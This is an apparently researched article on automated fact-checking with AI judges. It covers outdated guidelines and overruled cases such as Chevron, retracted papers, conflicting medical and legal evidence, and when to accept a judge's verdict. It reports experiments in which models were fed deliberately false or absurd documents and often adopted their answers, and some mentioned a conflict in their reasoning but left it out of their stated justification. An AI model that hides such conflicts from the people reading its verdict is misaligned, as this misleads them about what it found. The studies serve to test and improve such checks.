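The US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel on preventive care, has changed its advice on taking low-dose aspirin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke. The table gives a simplified version of that advice for people without a raised risk of bleeding. "High risk" means at least a 10% chance of cardiovascular disease within ten years.

| Age | April 2016 | April 2022 |
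|---|---|---|
| 40–49 | Not enough evidence to advise | Individual decision if at high risk |
| 50–59 | Start aspirin if at high risk | Individual decision if at high risk |
| 60–69 | Individual decision if at high risk | Don't start |
| 70 and over | Not enough evidence to advise | Don't start |

Suppose a chatbot writes, "The Task Force recommends that adults aged 50 to 59 at high cardiovascular risk start taking low-dose aspirin." This closely follows the 2016 statement, so a retriever that ranks passages by similarity would probably put the 2016 abstract near the top. That abstract calls the statement an update of advice from 2007 and 2009, so it looks current. A judge that reads only this abstract would choose "supported".

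If the search also returns the 2022 statement, the judge might choose "conflicting evidence", which is also wrong. The right label is "refuted", because the Task Force replaced its own earlier advice and there is no current disagreement to report.

A judge can also misread the newer statement, which covers only starting aspirin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke. A judge that takes it as a general warning against aspirin would flag correct advice for someone who has already had a heart attack or stroke.

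### Chevron after Loper Bright

In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that courts should accept a federal agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Lower courts applied this rule, known as Chevron deference, in thousands of decisions. On 28 June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and told courts to decide for themselves what a statute means. The older opinions are still in legal databases.

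A chatbot might still write, "When a federal statute is ambiguous, courts must defer to the agency's reasonable interpretation," and cite *Chevron*, which has been overruled. The case exists, the name matches the citation, and the sentence describes the holding accurately. Liu and colleagues' legal citation test includes five errors, but citing an overruled case isn't one of them, so an AI judge could check for all five perfectly and still accept the claim.

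The judge has to look for a later ruling. Ranking sources by authority wouldn't help, because *Chevron* is a Supreme Court ruling and many of the decisions that apply it come from federal appeals courts. Removing *Chevron* and running the judge again wouldn't help either, because those decisions would still support the claim.

An AI judge that finds *Loper Bright* should check how far the ruling goes. The Supreme Court wrote that it wasn't reopening earlier cases that had relied on *Chevron*, so a 2005 decision that upheld a particular agency rule can still be good law, and the judge shouldn't reject every case that cites *Chevron*. The claim "In 1984, the Supreme Court told courts to defer to agencies" also remains true as history.

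The date of the document under review matters for the same reason. A lawyer who relied on Chevron deference in a 2015 brief stated the law correctly, and an AI judge that applied today's law to that brief would wrongly flag an error.

### Recognising that one case overrules another

Finding a later ruling only helps if the AI judge understands how it affects the earlier one. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested this with 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases from an official list of overruled decisions. Five models were given the full text of each overruling decision, about 19,000 words on average, and asked whether it overruled the earlier case. They could answer "true", "false" or "unknown".

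When asked whether one decision had overruled another, GPT-5 correctly answered "true" for 178 pairs of cases, but answered "false" for 55 and "unknown" for 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "true" for 100 and "unknown" for 131. Gemini did much better on the open question of which cases the later decision overruled. It gave complete and correct answers for 173 pairs, so for at least 73 it named the overruled case but did not confirm the overruling. An AI judge could therefore ask the open question first and have software compare the answer with the cited case.

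The task was harder for older decisions. On the open question, GPT-5 was right for 82% of pairs in which the overruling decision came after 1953, but for only 35% of those from 1810 to 1881. The early group has 17 pairs, so its figure is rough.

The test doesn't measure how often a model would wrongly report that a valid case is no longer good law, because the right answer to the first question was always "true" and the test includes no later decisions that merely criticise or distinguish an earlier one. It also leaves out cases that the Court undermined without saying it was overruling them, which are probably harder to recognise. These models date from 2025, and current ones may do better.

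### Do AI models notice retractions?

A retracted paper is one that the journal has withdrawn after publication, often because the data or methods are unreliable. The paper usually stays online, and copies of its abstract may carry no warning.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models without search the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asked whether each had been retracted. He chose papers that had attracted a lot of attention online, and all had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended, so the training data had a good chance of covering the retractions.

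GPT-OSS 120B recognised 18% of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 12%. Of the 161 retractions, 125 were missed by all three models. Even when a model correctly reported a retraction, it usually gave the wrong reason. For a famous paper on superconductivity, Gemma gave fabricated data as the reason, while the journal's notice describes problems with how the paper reported its materials, measurements and data processing.

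The models were instructed to answer from the title and abstract, which may have lowered these scores. Many replies said only that the text gave no sign of a retraction. But a judge instructed to rely on the retrieved passages behaves the same way.

The models rarely made the opposite mistake of reporting a retraction that hadn't happened. In a comparison set of papers in good standing, they did so in 28 of about 48,800 usable replies based on titles and abstracts. But retractions are also rare. If 1 paper in 1,000 is retracted, a model with these error rates that checked 100,000 papers would correctly flag about 15 and wrongly flag about 57. A model's memory therefore can't replace looking up whether a paper has been retracted.

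Models are much better at recognising a retraction when the warning is in the text. Three retracted papers got into the comparison set by accident, all with "RETRACTED:" at the start of the title. When the three models read the full papers, they recognised the retraction in eight of nine replies.

A tool with access to search can still miss a retraction warning. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* reports a test of nine free AI tools, using broad requests for an overview of a topic and direct questions about particular papers. The best, ChatGPT 5, handled 8 of 15 retracted articles correctly. Three tools sold for scientific work, Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS, never produced a fully correct set of answers. With only 15 articles in the test, ChatGPT's true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 75%, but even 75% is too low for a safety check. Some tools were also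 inconsistent, including Consensus, which gave a different answer about a quarter of the time when the researchers repeated a query.

In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, researchers wrote one question about each of 93 retracted papers on stem cells. ChatGPT-4o based its answer on a retracted paper 74 times, Grok 3 did so 53 times, and DeepSeek once. DeepSeek's low count may have little to do with noticing retractions. ChatGPT-4o was the best of the three at identifying the paper behind a question, and a model that can't find a retracted paper can't rely on it. Better retrieval could therefore lead AI judges to rely on retracted papers more often, unless they also check each paper's status.

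### Where searches for changing facts go wrong

A judge can miss an update because it wrote a poor query, because the search returned the wrong pages, or because it had the right page and still chose the old answer. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, separated these causes on 144 questions about fast-changing facts in areas such as sport, finance and politics. For each wrong answer, their system does the following:

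1. It checks whether the search found the pages needed to answer the question, or other pages with the same information.
2. If not, it reads the queries. A query that didn't ask for the missing information counts as a query failure. If the query was adequate, the fault lies with retrieval.
3. It gives the model only the pages with the right evidence. If the model still answers wrongly, it has misread them.
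4. If the model now answers correctly, the system adds the other search results back. A wrong answer at this point means that those results distracted the model.

The system runs the last two steps even when the search failed, so one wrong answer can have several causes. Before applying the system, the researchers set aside cases where the model's answer was right and the reference answer or the grading was wrong.

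Poor use of evidence played a part in 88.9% of GPT-5.4's failures and all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Query and retrieval failures together played a part in 27.8% and 23.1%. The published percentages and significance tests imply these counts:

| Cause | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Use of evidence only | 13 | 20 |
| Query or retrieval only | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 18 | 26 |

In most of these failures, the model had found the evidence it needed. Hu and colleagues conclude that reasoning over the evidence is now the main bottleneck, and that distraction by conflicting pages accounts for the larger part of it.

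This conclusion depends on having a good search tool. GPT-5.4 answered 70.1% of the questions correctly with OpenAI's own search and 48.6% with no search. With two outside tools, Tavily and DuckDuckGo, it did worse than with no search, scoring 41.0% and 36.1%. The sample of failures is also small, and the questions are harder than usual because the writers of the largest group of questions revised them until leading models got them wrong.

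### Old facts on new pages

Hu and colleagues found that a model can do well on earlier tests simply by choosing the most recent page, because nearly all the misleading pages are older than the correct one. They therefore built a test with fixed sets of pages and several kinds of distraction. GPT-5.4 mini always had the correct pages, and the table shows what happened as the researchers added other pages.

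| Pages added to the correct ones | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.8% |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% |
| Outdated pages and pages that answer a slightly different question | 55.6% |
| The same mix, with some old pages given new dates and some invented facts | 43.1% |
| That last set with the web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

GPT-5.4 mini handled plainly old pages fairly well. It did worse with recent pages that answered a different question, and worst when old or false information carried a new date. In medicine, a clinic might publish a page in 2025 that repeats the 2016 aspirin advice, or a new guideline might recommend aspirin after a heart attack. Neither would replace the Task Force's 2022 statement, even though both would be newer.

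The model also relied heavily on the dates. When the researchers swapped the dates of the correct and outdated pages but left the text unchanged, accuracy fell by 7.3 percentage points. A wrong date in a judge's records could therefore reduce the judge's accuracy.

Researchers tested two remedies that a judge could copy. In the first, the model assessed each page's relevance, fit with the question and reliability before answering. This raised accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6% on the set with misdated and invented pages, but made no useful difference when the added pages were only outdated. In the second, the model put each page's answer, date and source into a structured record and compared the records. Accuracy on the misdated and invented set fell to 35.4%, so writing down the dates isn't enough.

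*When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026), which Krishna and colleagues cite, found that larger models could state the relevant distinction in time but didn't consistently apply it in their final answers. A judge with this fault could write that the 2022 statement replaced the 2016 one and still label the old advice "supported". As with GPT-5.5's double-counting of papers from the same trial, it might help to give the judge an explicit rule, in this case that an issuing body's newer statement replaces its older one. Nobody seems to have tested this.

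### What the collections leave out

Many judges never see when their sources were published. Huang and colleagues used medical passages from a collection called MedRAG. Its PubMed passages have a title, text and a PubMed number, but no publication date. Its passages from textbooks and StatPearls have neither a date nor a PubMed number. Unless the text mentions a year, a judge can't tell whether advice dates from 2016 or 2022.

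Developers can fix much of this before the judge runs. PubMed records give publication dates and mark retracted papers, so software can look up each paper's PubMed number and attach its date and retraction status to the passage. For textbooks, it can at least attach the year of the edition. These fixes can't add guidelines published after the collection was made, so the judge also needs a live search.

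CourtListener gives the date of each decision and lists later decisions that cite it, but doesn't show whether the case is still good law. For *Chevron*, the list has thousands of decisions, and nothing marks *Loper Bright* as the one that overruled it. An AI judge can narrow the list to later rulings by the same court or a higher one, then search those for "overrule". This would find an explicit overruling like *Loper Bright*, but would miss a decision that rejected the old rule without using that word, or a change that a legislature made by statute.

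Lawyers check whether a case is still good law with commercial citators such as Shepard's, from LexisNexis, and KeyCite, from Westlaw, which record how later decisions treated the case and warn when one has overruled or criticised it. A warning may not affect the point being checked, because a case can decide several points and the later court may have rejected only one of them. The services also have to interpret the later decision, and in a 2018 comparison the law librarian Paul Hellyer found that Shepard's, KeyCite and a third citator, BCite, often disagreed about whether a later decision had treated an earlier one negatively. An AI judge should therefore read the later decision when there is a warning, and shouldn't take the absence of a warning as proof that the case still stands.

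For scientific papers, the Retraction Watch database is free and lets software look up a paper by its DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign. It can't list a bad paper until the journal acts, which may take years. An entry doesn't always mean a retraction, so the judge needs to record what kind of notice it found. Thelwall drew papers from a Retraction Watch list of 217 with abstracts, 44 of which had prompted concerns but had not been withdrawn.

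A retraction doesn't make every claim in the paper false. The journal may have retracted it for plagiarism, or several sound studies may support the same finding. The judge should exclude the paper and any news stories or later analyses based on it, then decide the claim on the remaining evidence. Systematic reviews need particular attention because a review that pooled a retracted trial with others may carry no warning.

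### Dating the verdict

These checks fit into a short procedure that a judge can follow for each important claim:

1. **Date the claim.** Decide what time it describes. "Courts must defer" is about the law when the chatbot wrote it, while "In 1984, the Court held" is about 1984. For an older document, use the date of the document.
2. **Date the source.** Record when its advice or rule applied, and separately when the page appeared. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) draws this distinction for systems that store facts, because the time when a system reads something isn't necessarily the time when the world changed. A 2025 web page that repeats 2016 advice gets the date 2016.
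3. **Look for a successor.** Search by the issuing body and the topic, leaving out the claimed answer. Check the body's own website for guidelines, a citator or later rulings for cases, and a retraction database for papers.
4. **Confirm that the successor covers the claim.** It should address the same patients, treatment or legal point. If it does, decide the claim on the successor and keep the old source only as history.
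5. **Record the date for which the verdict holds.** Give the date of the search, the version of the source and the places searched for a replacement.

| | Aspirin claim | *Chevron* claim |
|---|---|---|
| Time the claim describes | When the chatbot answered | When the chatbot answered |
| Source that agrees with it | Task Force statement, 2016 | *Chevron*, 1984 |
| Query for a successor | Task Force aspirin recommendation, latest version | Supreme Court decisions overruling *Chevron* |
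| Successor | Task Force statement, 2022 | *Loper Bright*, 2024 |
| Verdict for an answer written in 2025 | Refuted | Refuted |
| Verdict for an answer written in 2020 | Supported | Supported |

Software should handle as much of this as possible, because models often fail to apply a date they have recognised. It can attach dates and retraction notices, search for a replacement every time, and reject any "supported" verdict on a claim about the present if its only source has a known replacement. The judge then only has to decide whether the replacement covers the claim. If the software finds no date for a source, the judge can still use it for facts that rarely change, such as where an organ is, but not as the only support for a dose or a legal rule.

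Developers should test the procedure on sources that newer ones have replaced and on old sources that are still correct. *Miranda v. Arizona* dates from 1966 and still binds American courts, so an AI judge that treats every old source as outdated would wrongly reject it. The expert labels in the test set also need dates. Of the faulty reference answers that Hu and colleagues found, 76% were wrong because the answer had changed, and another 10% because the source page no longer supported the answer.

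Stored verdicts go out of date in the same way. A verdict accepting the aspirin claim would have been right in March 2022 but wrong by May. Saving each verdict with its source lets software find and recheck every affected verdict as soon as a guideline, ruling or paper changes status.

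## Giving a verdict when the evidence conflicts

Documents may still disagree after a judge has set aside the outdated, repeated and off-topic ones. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that searches for a quarter of open-domain questions return contradictory documents, even when the question is unambiguous. If the search returns both sides, the judge has to decide whether one is wrong or the matter is unsettled, but it will miss the conflict if the search returns only one.

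### When the search returns one side

*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a single document can sway a model. The study used 81 yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight, and 920 pairs of web pages that gave opposite answers. Each model answered with no document, with one, and with both in either order. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) repeated the test with the same prompts on six open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows the share of correct answers.

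| Documents given | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1-mini | Average of six open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 80.2% | 82.4% |
| The right one | 97.5% | 95.5% | 91.6% |
| The wrong one | 64.5% | 42.3% | 42.5% |
| Both, right one first | 94.5% | 83.3% | 82.5% |
| Both, wrong one first | 81.1% | 78.8% | 71.4% |

The right answer is "no" for 73.5% of the pairs, so always answering "no" would score close to what GPT-4o scores when it has no document. The changes from row to row are more informative than the scores themselves.

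Accuracy fell with the wrong document partly because the prompt told the models to answer from the document. A model that always followed this instruction would score 0% when the document was wrong. GPT-4o contradicted the wrong document in nearly two-thirds of cases, which broke the instruction but gave the right answer. The judges in the MedExpert study also had to rely only on their passages. A judge that follows such an instruction will accept a false claim whenever the search finds only a page that supports the claim.

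Obedience to the documents can't explain why their order matters. In Han and colleagues' test, swapping the two documents changed 11.4% to 25.2% of answers, depending on the model, and all six models did better with the right document first. The newest model, Qwen3.5-9B, lost only 2.1 percentage points when the wrong document came first. But it had the largest drop of the six when given only the wrong document, from 87.2% to 36.5%.

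Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested five larger current models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They chose 86 exam questions in health, psychology and economics that every model could reliably answer from memory. For each question, each model read a document, written by a language model, that argued for a wrong answer. It then had to pick an answer and briefly justify it. The models chose the document's answer more than half the time. Across these questions and two older sets, only about a third of responses mentioned that the document contradicted what the model knew.

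GPT-5.4 and Claude resisted the false documents best. Gemini and the two open models often mentioned the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the justification, so a person reading only the verdict would not learn of it. When Luo and colleagues put the false documents into realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which readers are also least likely to catch.

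All these models were answering questions, while a judge grades someone else's answer. According to *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), earlier work hadn't systematically studied judges whose own beliefs conflict with a supplied reference. Seeing the claim might make a judge more likely to notice a bad document, or it might make the judge more likely to trust the document if the two agree.

### Evidence that no doctor would believe

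A judge could use its own knowledge to resist a bad document, but it needs some way to tell when to trust that knowledge over the document. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested this with absurd evidence. They took 203 questions comparing two treatments, each with the trials that a Cochrane review had used to answer it. They then had a model replace the treatment's name throughout with an invented word (such as "blirbex") or with the name of a medical treatment for something else, an everyday object (such as a bowling ball), or a poison or illegal drug. This produced 809 altered items.

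Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to choose whether the outcome was higher, lower, no different or uncertain. When the treatment was swapped for a poison or an everyday object, they mostly still gave the answer that the original trials supported. Even when the models were told to be sceptical, the swap raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points in every model. With poisons, up to 80% of outputs gave no sign that anything was wrong. One response tried to calculate how many patients in the "ladder" group had started HIV treatment. Another assumed that "SIM card" meant a flat, absorbable material.

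The models could give the better answer at least some of the time, because they chose "uncertain" more often when they had no trials to read. But the task also encouraged them to follow the trials. The questions ask what the given studies found, so a model that reports a heroin trial's findings has answered the question as asked.

Faithfulness is useful because a judge may have to assess drugs approved after its training ended, whose names are as unfamiliar to it as the invented word "blirbex". A judge that distrusted every unfamiliar treatment would reject sound claims about new drugs. It should therefore accept the trials of blirbex and question those of mustard gas, but the models treated them much alike.

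Mo and colleagues tried two remedies on two small models. In one, the model was given a warning, generated by another model, that the evidence looked implausible. In the other, the model first answered from memory and was then shown its answer beside the trials. Both remedies slightly reduced the models' trust in the evidence, but the models still tended to accept it. A judge might do better if it reported separately whether the passage supports the claim and whether the passage is believable given the judge's other knowledge. If the two results conflict, a person should look at the passage. This arrangement is untested, and sometimes the judge's knowledge will be wrong rather than the passage.

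### Five kinds of conflict

In *HealthContradict*, one document in every pair is wrong by design. Real disagreements have other causes, and the right response depends on the cause.

| Kind of conflict | Example | What the judge should do |
|---|---|---|
| One source is wrong | One page dates the University of Warsaw to 1816, and another gives a false year | Decide for the better source |
| Trials studied different people | A lower blood pressure target helped in one trial but not clearly in another | Check which group the claim covers |
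| Guideline bodies weigh the same evidence differently | How often to have a mammogram | Say which body recommends what |
| Courts in different places disagree | Whether a therapist must warn a patient's intended victim | Find out which place the question concerns |
| The question is still open | Two ways of measuring the universe's expansion give about 67 and 73 kilometres per second per megaparsec | Flag a claim that treats either figure as settled |

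*Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) sorts conflicts differently. It reuses a prompt by Cattan and colleagues that separates outdated information from misinformation and has a category for answers that differ without contradicting each other. This category is useful because a search on a vague question can return several correct answers.

The blood pressure example shows how easily a judge could pick the wrong explanation. In 2015 the SPRINT trial, which excluded people with diabetes, found that aiming for a systolic pressure below 120, instead of below 140, prevented deaths and cardiovascular events such as heart attacks. An earlier trial, ACCORD, tested the same targets in people with type 2 diabetes and found no significant reduction in its main outcome. A judge could reasonably have concluded that the lower target helps only people without diabetes. But in 2024 BPROAD,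 a much larger trial in people with type 2 diabetes, found that the lower target helped them too, so ACCORD may have been too small to detect the benefit.

Any two trials differ in some way, so a judge can always explain conflicting results by saying the patients were different. Unless a trial has compared the two groups of patients directly, the judge should offer this explanation only as a possibility.

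A judge also needs to find the disagreement, and it can't rely on memory for this. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on documented disagreements. On average, the models recalled the dispute completely for 38.9% of questions where the sources had measured something differently, and for 30.5% where they had used different definitions. The figure was about 18% where the sources described different points in time or simply reported different facts. Searching for opposing evidence, as recommended for queries, is therefore worth the effort on claims where a dispute would matter.

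### A medical disagreement: mammograms at 40

Suppose a 42-year-old American woman at average risk of breast cancer asks a chatbot about screening, and it replies, "Women should have a mammogram every year from age 40." The judge finds four official sources.

| Source | Advice for women at average risk | Does it back the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| American College of Radiology | Every year from 40 | Yes |
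| US Preventive Services Task Force, 2024 | Every two years from 40 to 74 | No, it recommends longer gaps |
| American Cancer Society, 2015 | Optional at 40 to 44, every year at 45 to 54 | Only from age 45 |
| Britain's National Health Service | Every three years from 50 until 71 | No, but it covers another country |

The bodies draw on much of the same research but disagree about how to weigh the benefits of more frequent screening against its harms. More frequent screening finds some cancers earlier, but it also causes more false alarms and leads to treatment for some cancers that would never have done harm. Further searching won't find a document that settles how to weigh these effects. Ranking the sources by type doesn't resolve the conflict either, because all four are official advice from expert or public bodies, and removing the British programme still leaves the American bodies disagreeing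 among themselves.

A judge that read only one source would choose "supported" if it happened to read the College's advice and "refuted" if it happened to read the Task Force's. The right label is "conflicting evidence", and the answer's mistake is to present one body's advice as agreed. The claim would be supported if it named its source, as in "The American College of Radiology recommends a mammogram every year from age 40".

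A judge can still reject some positions when experts disagree. If the chatbot had recommended a mammogram every six months from age 20, the judge should choose "refuted", because none of the bodies recommends anything close to that for women at average risk.

### A legal disagreement: a therapist's duty to warn

A chatbot might also write, "A therapist must warn anyone whom a patient seriously threatens to harm." In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim, which can mean warning the victim. In *Thapar v. Zezulka* (1999), the Texas Supreme Court declined to impose a duty to warn, partly because a state confidentiality law let therapists report a threat to the police or medical staff but not to the person threatened.

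Each court has the final word on its own state's law, so this disagreement could last indefinitely, but it is easier to handle than the disagreement about mammograms. If the user lives in Texas, *Thapar* governs and the AI judge should choose "refuted", unless a later statute has changed the rule. In California, the claim is broadly right but too narrow, because the duty is to protect the victim and a warning is one way to do that. If nobody has mentioned a state, the answer should have said that the law varies.

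Before 2021, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether employees broke a computer crime law by misusing a database they had permission to use. If an appeals court had ruled on the question, its ruling settled the matter for the lower courts in its circuit. In circuits without such a ruling, "courts disagree" was the correct answer until the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* that this misuse did not break that law.

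### The case against true-or-false verdicts

Joseph and colleagues go further than asking for a "conflicting" label and argue that a single verdict is the wrong output for many medical claims. The low agreement between their five experts is only one of their reasons.

One part of the argument is that a verdict can be right about the claim and still mislead the person who made it. In the Reddit post about herbs and the menstrual cycle, the poster took medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and felt that it stopped working in the last ten days of each cycle. Her doctor had suggested contraceptive pills, and she wondered about herbs instead. A verdict of "supported" on "herbs help regulate the cycle" wouldn't tell her whether her medication would work better. It would also seem to confirm her belief that the cycle was interfering with it, which the experts considered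 wrong. (That belief is itself open to dispute, since small clinical reports have described the same pattern.)

Experts who chose different labels also often accepted one another's explanations as valid, so forcing them to choose a label may create disagreement that isn't in their reasoning. Joseph and colleagues therefore propose a system that clarifies with the person what they mean, searches for evidence, and explains the range of expert opinion. If it found no evidence, it would report that and suggest a related question that research has addressed. If it couldn't get clarification, it could list the possible meanings and check each one.

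This is persuasive for vague claims from patients, but less so for answers from chatbots. A chatbot has the user's question and chooses its own words, so a claim too vague to check is a fault in the answer that a judge can report. Many errors in expert fields, such as an invented court case or a dose ten times too high, are also plain enough to judge without a range of perspectives. The evidence about explanations is informal, because it comes from group discussions in which accepting a colleague's reasoning had no consequences for the participants. Joseph and colleagues haven't built or tested the dialogue system, and they acknowledge that it would be slower and harder to scale.

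### Scoring answers that contain contested claims

A developer who wants to know whether an update made a chatbot worse has to compare thousands of answers, which requires a numerical score. Scoring doesn't require a true-or-false verdict on every claim, and forcing one can make the worse chatbot score higher. This invented example has 100 claims from each of two chatbots.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
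|---|---|---|
| Supported | 78 | 72 |
| Refuted or no evidence | 20 | 16 |
| Conflicting evidence | 2 | 12 |
| Score if conflicting claims count as wrong | 78% | 72% |
| Score if conflicting claims count as right | 80% | 84% |

Chatbot A wins under one rule and Chatbot B under the other. Instead of choosing between the rules, the developer can check whether the answers told the reader about each dispute. If B's answers did so for 10 of its 12 contested claims and A's did so for neither of its two, giving credit for those 10 puts B ahead, 82% to 78%.

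Jung and colleagues use a different formula for health conclusions. They multiply the share of an answer's facts that a Cochrane review supports by one minus the share it contradicts. If the review supports six of an answer's ten facts and contradicts two, the answer scores 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48. They also measure how many of the review's conclusions the answer covers, and combine the two figures into an F1 score.

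The best research agent scored 0.337 when the researchers blocked its access to the Cochrane reviews. Consumer tools that could open the reviews scored between 0.361 and 0.522. A true fact that the review doesn't mention adds nothing to the score, so these scores aren't error rates. The method also depends on Cochrane's reviewers having already decided how to describe any conflict in the evidence, and most claims have no such review.

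### Three possible outputs

A judge that isn't limited to true-or-false verdicts could label the evidence as conflicting, rate how certain the claim is, or report whether the answer being checked mentions the dispute, depending on which suits the claim.

| Claim | Conflict label | Graded certainty | Check that the answer reports the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The University of Warsaw dates from 1816 | Misleading if one false page triggers it | High | Nothing to report |
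| A lower blood pressure target helps people with diabetes | Useful, but hides which trial is larger | Suits it well | Should mention the earlier trial |
| Women should have a mammogram every year from 40 | Correct | Misses the reason for the dispute | Should say that the bodies disagree |
| A therapist must warn a threatened person (no state given) | Correct | Doesn't fit | Should say that the law varies by state |

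**The conflict label** is the easiest to produce. In *ConflictScore*, a model labels each document separately as supporting a claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it, and code reports a conflict when at least one document supports the claim and at least one contradicts it. Because the model reads the documents separately, their order can't change the result, but the model also can't combine two passages in different documents that settle a claim only when read together.

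With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method found 90.1% of the conflicts in a set of 2,293 general-knowledge items, and 98.0% of the conflicts it reported were real. More than half of the items contained a conflict. If only one in 20 did, about a third of the conflicts it reported would be false alarms. The method also gives every document equal weight. Some of the test items mix genuine pages with altered ones, so a correct answer stated without caveats would count as overconfident because a false page contradicts it. A judge should therefore assess how reliable its sources are before it looks for conflicts.

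**Graded certainty** already has a standard form in medicine. Cochrane reviewers use GRADE, which rates the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and drops for problems such as bias, inconsistent results or patients unlike those in question. GRADE would describe the blood pressure evidence well, but it works badly for mammograms because two bodies can agree on how certain the evidence is and still give different advice.

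A model's own confidence is no substitute for such a rating. In Han and colleagues' test, models with no document had higher confidence in a correct answer than in an incorrect one in 66.5% of comparisons. With only the wrong document, the figure was 47.7%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. Agreement between AI judges isn't enough either. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 graded 2,705 replies from personal assistants, and their total scores had a correlation of 0.838, but two judges can agree that closely and still make the same mistakes.

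**Checking that the answer reports the dispute** is a simpler task. Once the judge has established that the radiologists and the Task Force disagree, it only has to decide whether the answer mentions this. Jung and colleagues' results suggest that such questions are easier. Their two doctors agreed more often on whether an answer covered a given point than on whether a review supported a fact. The AI judge agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed with each other. For coverage, its average kappa with them was 0.695, compared with 0.658 between the doctors. For support, the values were 0.512 and 0.519.

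This check can reward false balance. An answer about whether the measles vaccine causes autism shouldn't lose marks for leaving out a retracted paper's claim that it does. The judge should apply the check only to disputes that remain after it has weighed the sources and confirmed that they are current. It should also look for an explanation of what the experts disagree about, because a 42-year-old can't weigh her choices knowing only that "some experts disagree".

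For most uses, the best approach is for the judge to label the claim as contested, note the kind of conflict, and check whether the answer reports it. A certainty rating is worth adding for claims about whether a treatment works. Developers can still calculate a score from these results, as long as they publish the number of contested claims beside it.

Before relying on any of this, a developer should test the judge on two equal-sized sets of claims. In one set, a false document contradicts a true one, and the judge has to choose the right side. In the other, experts have confirmed that the dispute is real, and the judge has to report it. Using both sets will expose a judge that always picks a side or always calls the claim contested.

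## Deciding when to accept a verdict and when to ask an expert

None of the judges described so far is accurate enough for a developer to accept every verdict, and paying experts to check every claim would remove the reason for using a judge. The developer therefore has to decide which verdicts to accept. A judge that reasons well can still miss most errors, so the developer can't rely on its written reasoning alone to decide.

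### Sound reasoning and missed errors

Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 examine 281 pieces of written reasoning from each of the six judges in the MedExpert study. Claude checked each piece for mistakes at six steps and counted it as sound only if every step was right. Claude's labels agreed only moderately with human labels, so the figures are approximate.

| Step | GPT-5.4: share with a mistake | Mistral Small 3: share with a mistake |
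|---|---|---|
| Choosing which passages to use | 3.6% | 22.4% |
| Understanding them | 1.4% | 16.0% |
| Drawing a conclusion from them | 8.2% | 23.8% |
| Expressing the right amount of confidence | 5.3% | 17.8% |
| Giving the label that matches the reasoning | 0.4% | 0% |
| Using only the evidence provided | 0% | 2.8% |
| **Sound at all six steps** | 89% | 64% |
| **Errors caught, out of 86** | 22 | 30 |

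GPT-5.4 usually reasoned soundly but caught only about a quarter of the errors. Both can be true because the six steps measure only how a judge handles the passages it receives. If no passage contradicts a false claim, a judge can read them all correctly and still accept the claim.

Luck is unlikely to explain all of Mistral Small 3's high recall, although Huang and colleagues attribute it mostly to lucky guesses. Mistral flagged about 55 sentences in the rechecked subset and caught 30 errors, whereas picking 55 at random would have caught about 21. The 64% figure describes Mistral's reasoning in general, so someone would have to examine the reasoning behind those 30 catches to find out whether they were lucky.

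An obvious fault in the reasoning is a good reason to distrust a verdict, but sound reasoning isn't enough to accept one.

### More reasoning effort

Huang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 at three levels of reasoning effort on the 677 claims in the rechecked subset. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The false alarms are estimates from the published scores.

| Effort | Reasoning tokens | Errors caught | False alarms | Cost |
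|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 57,398 | 22 | 17 | $3.54 |
| Medium | 208,669 | 20 | 15 | $4.33 |
| High | 466,052 | 22 | 10 | $5.66 |

Recall was 25.6% at both low and high effort, although the judge used eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort. Huang and colleagues conclude that the extra tokens were useless hedging. But false alarms seem to have fallen from 17 to 10, which could be chance with numbers this small. If the drop is real, high effort would be worth the extra $2.12, because it would save an expert about 42 minutes of reviewing false alarms, at six minutes each.

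### Search results the judge never opens

A judge can't make up for not reading a page by reasoning more. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested models on 225 facts that had changed after the models' training, such as company bosses, athletes' clubs and the text of drug labels. In one test on 8 August 2026, they asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, whether "Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal" was accurate. Luna searched once, received 18 results, opened none and accepted the claim, citing an old article on PayPal's own site. The claim was out of date because Enrique Lores had become chief executive on 1 March.

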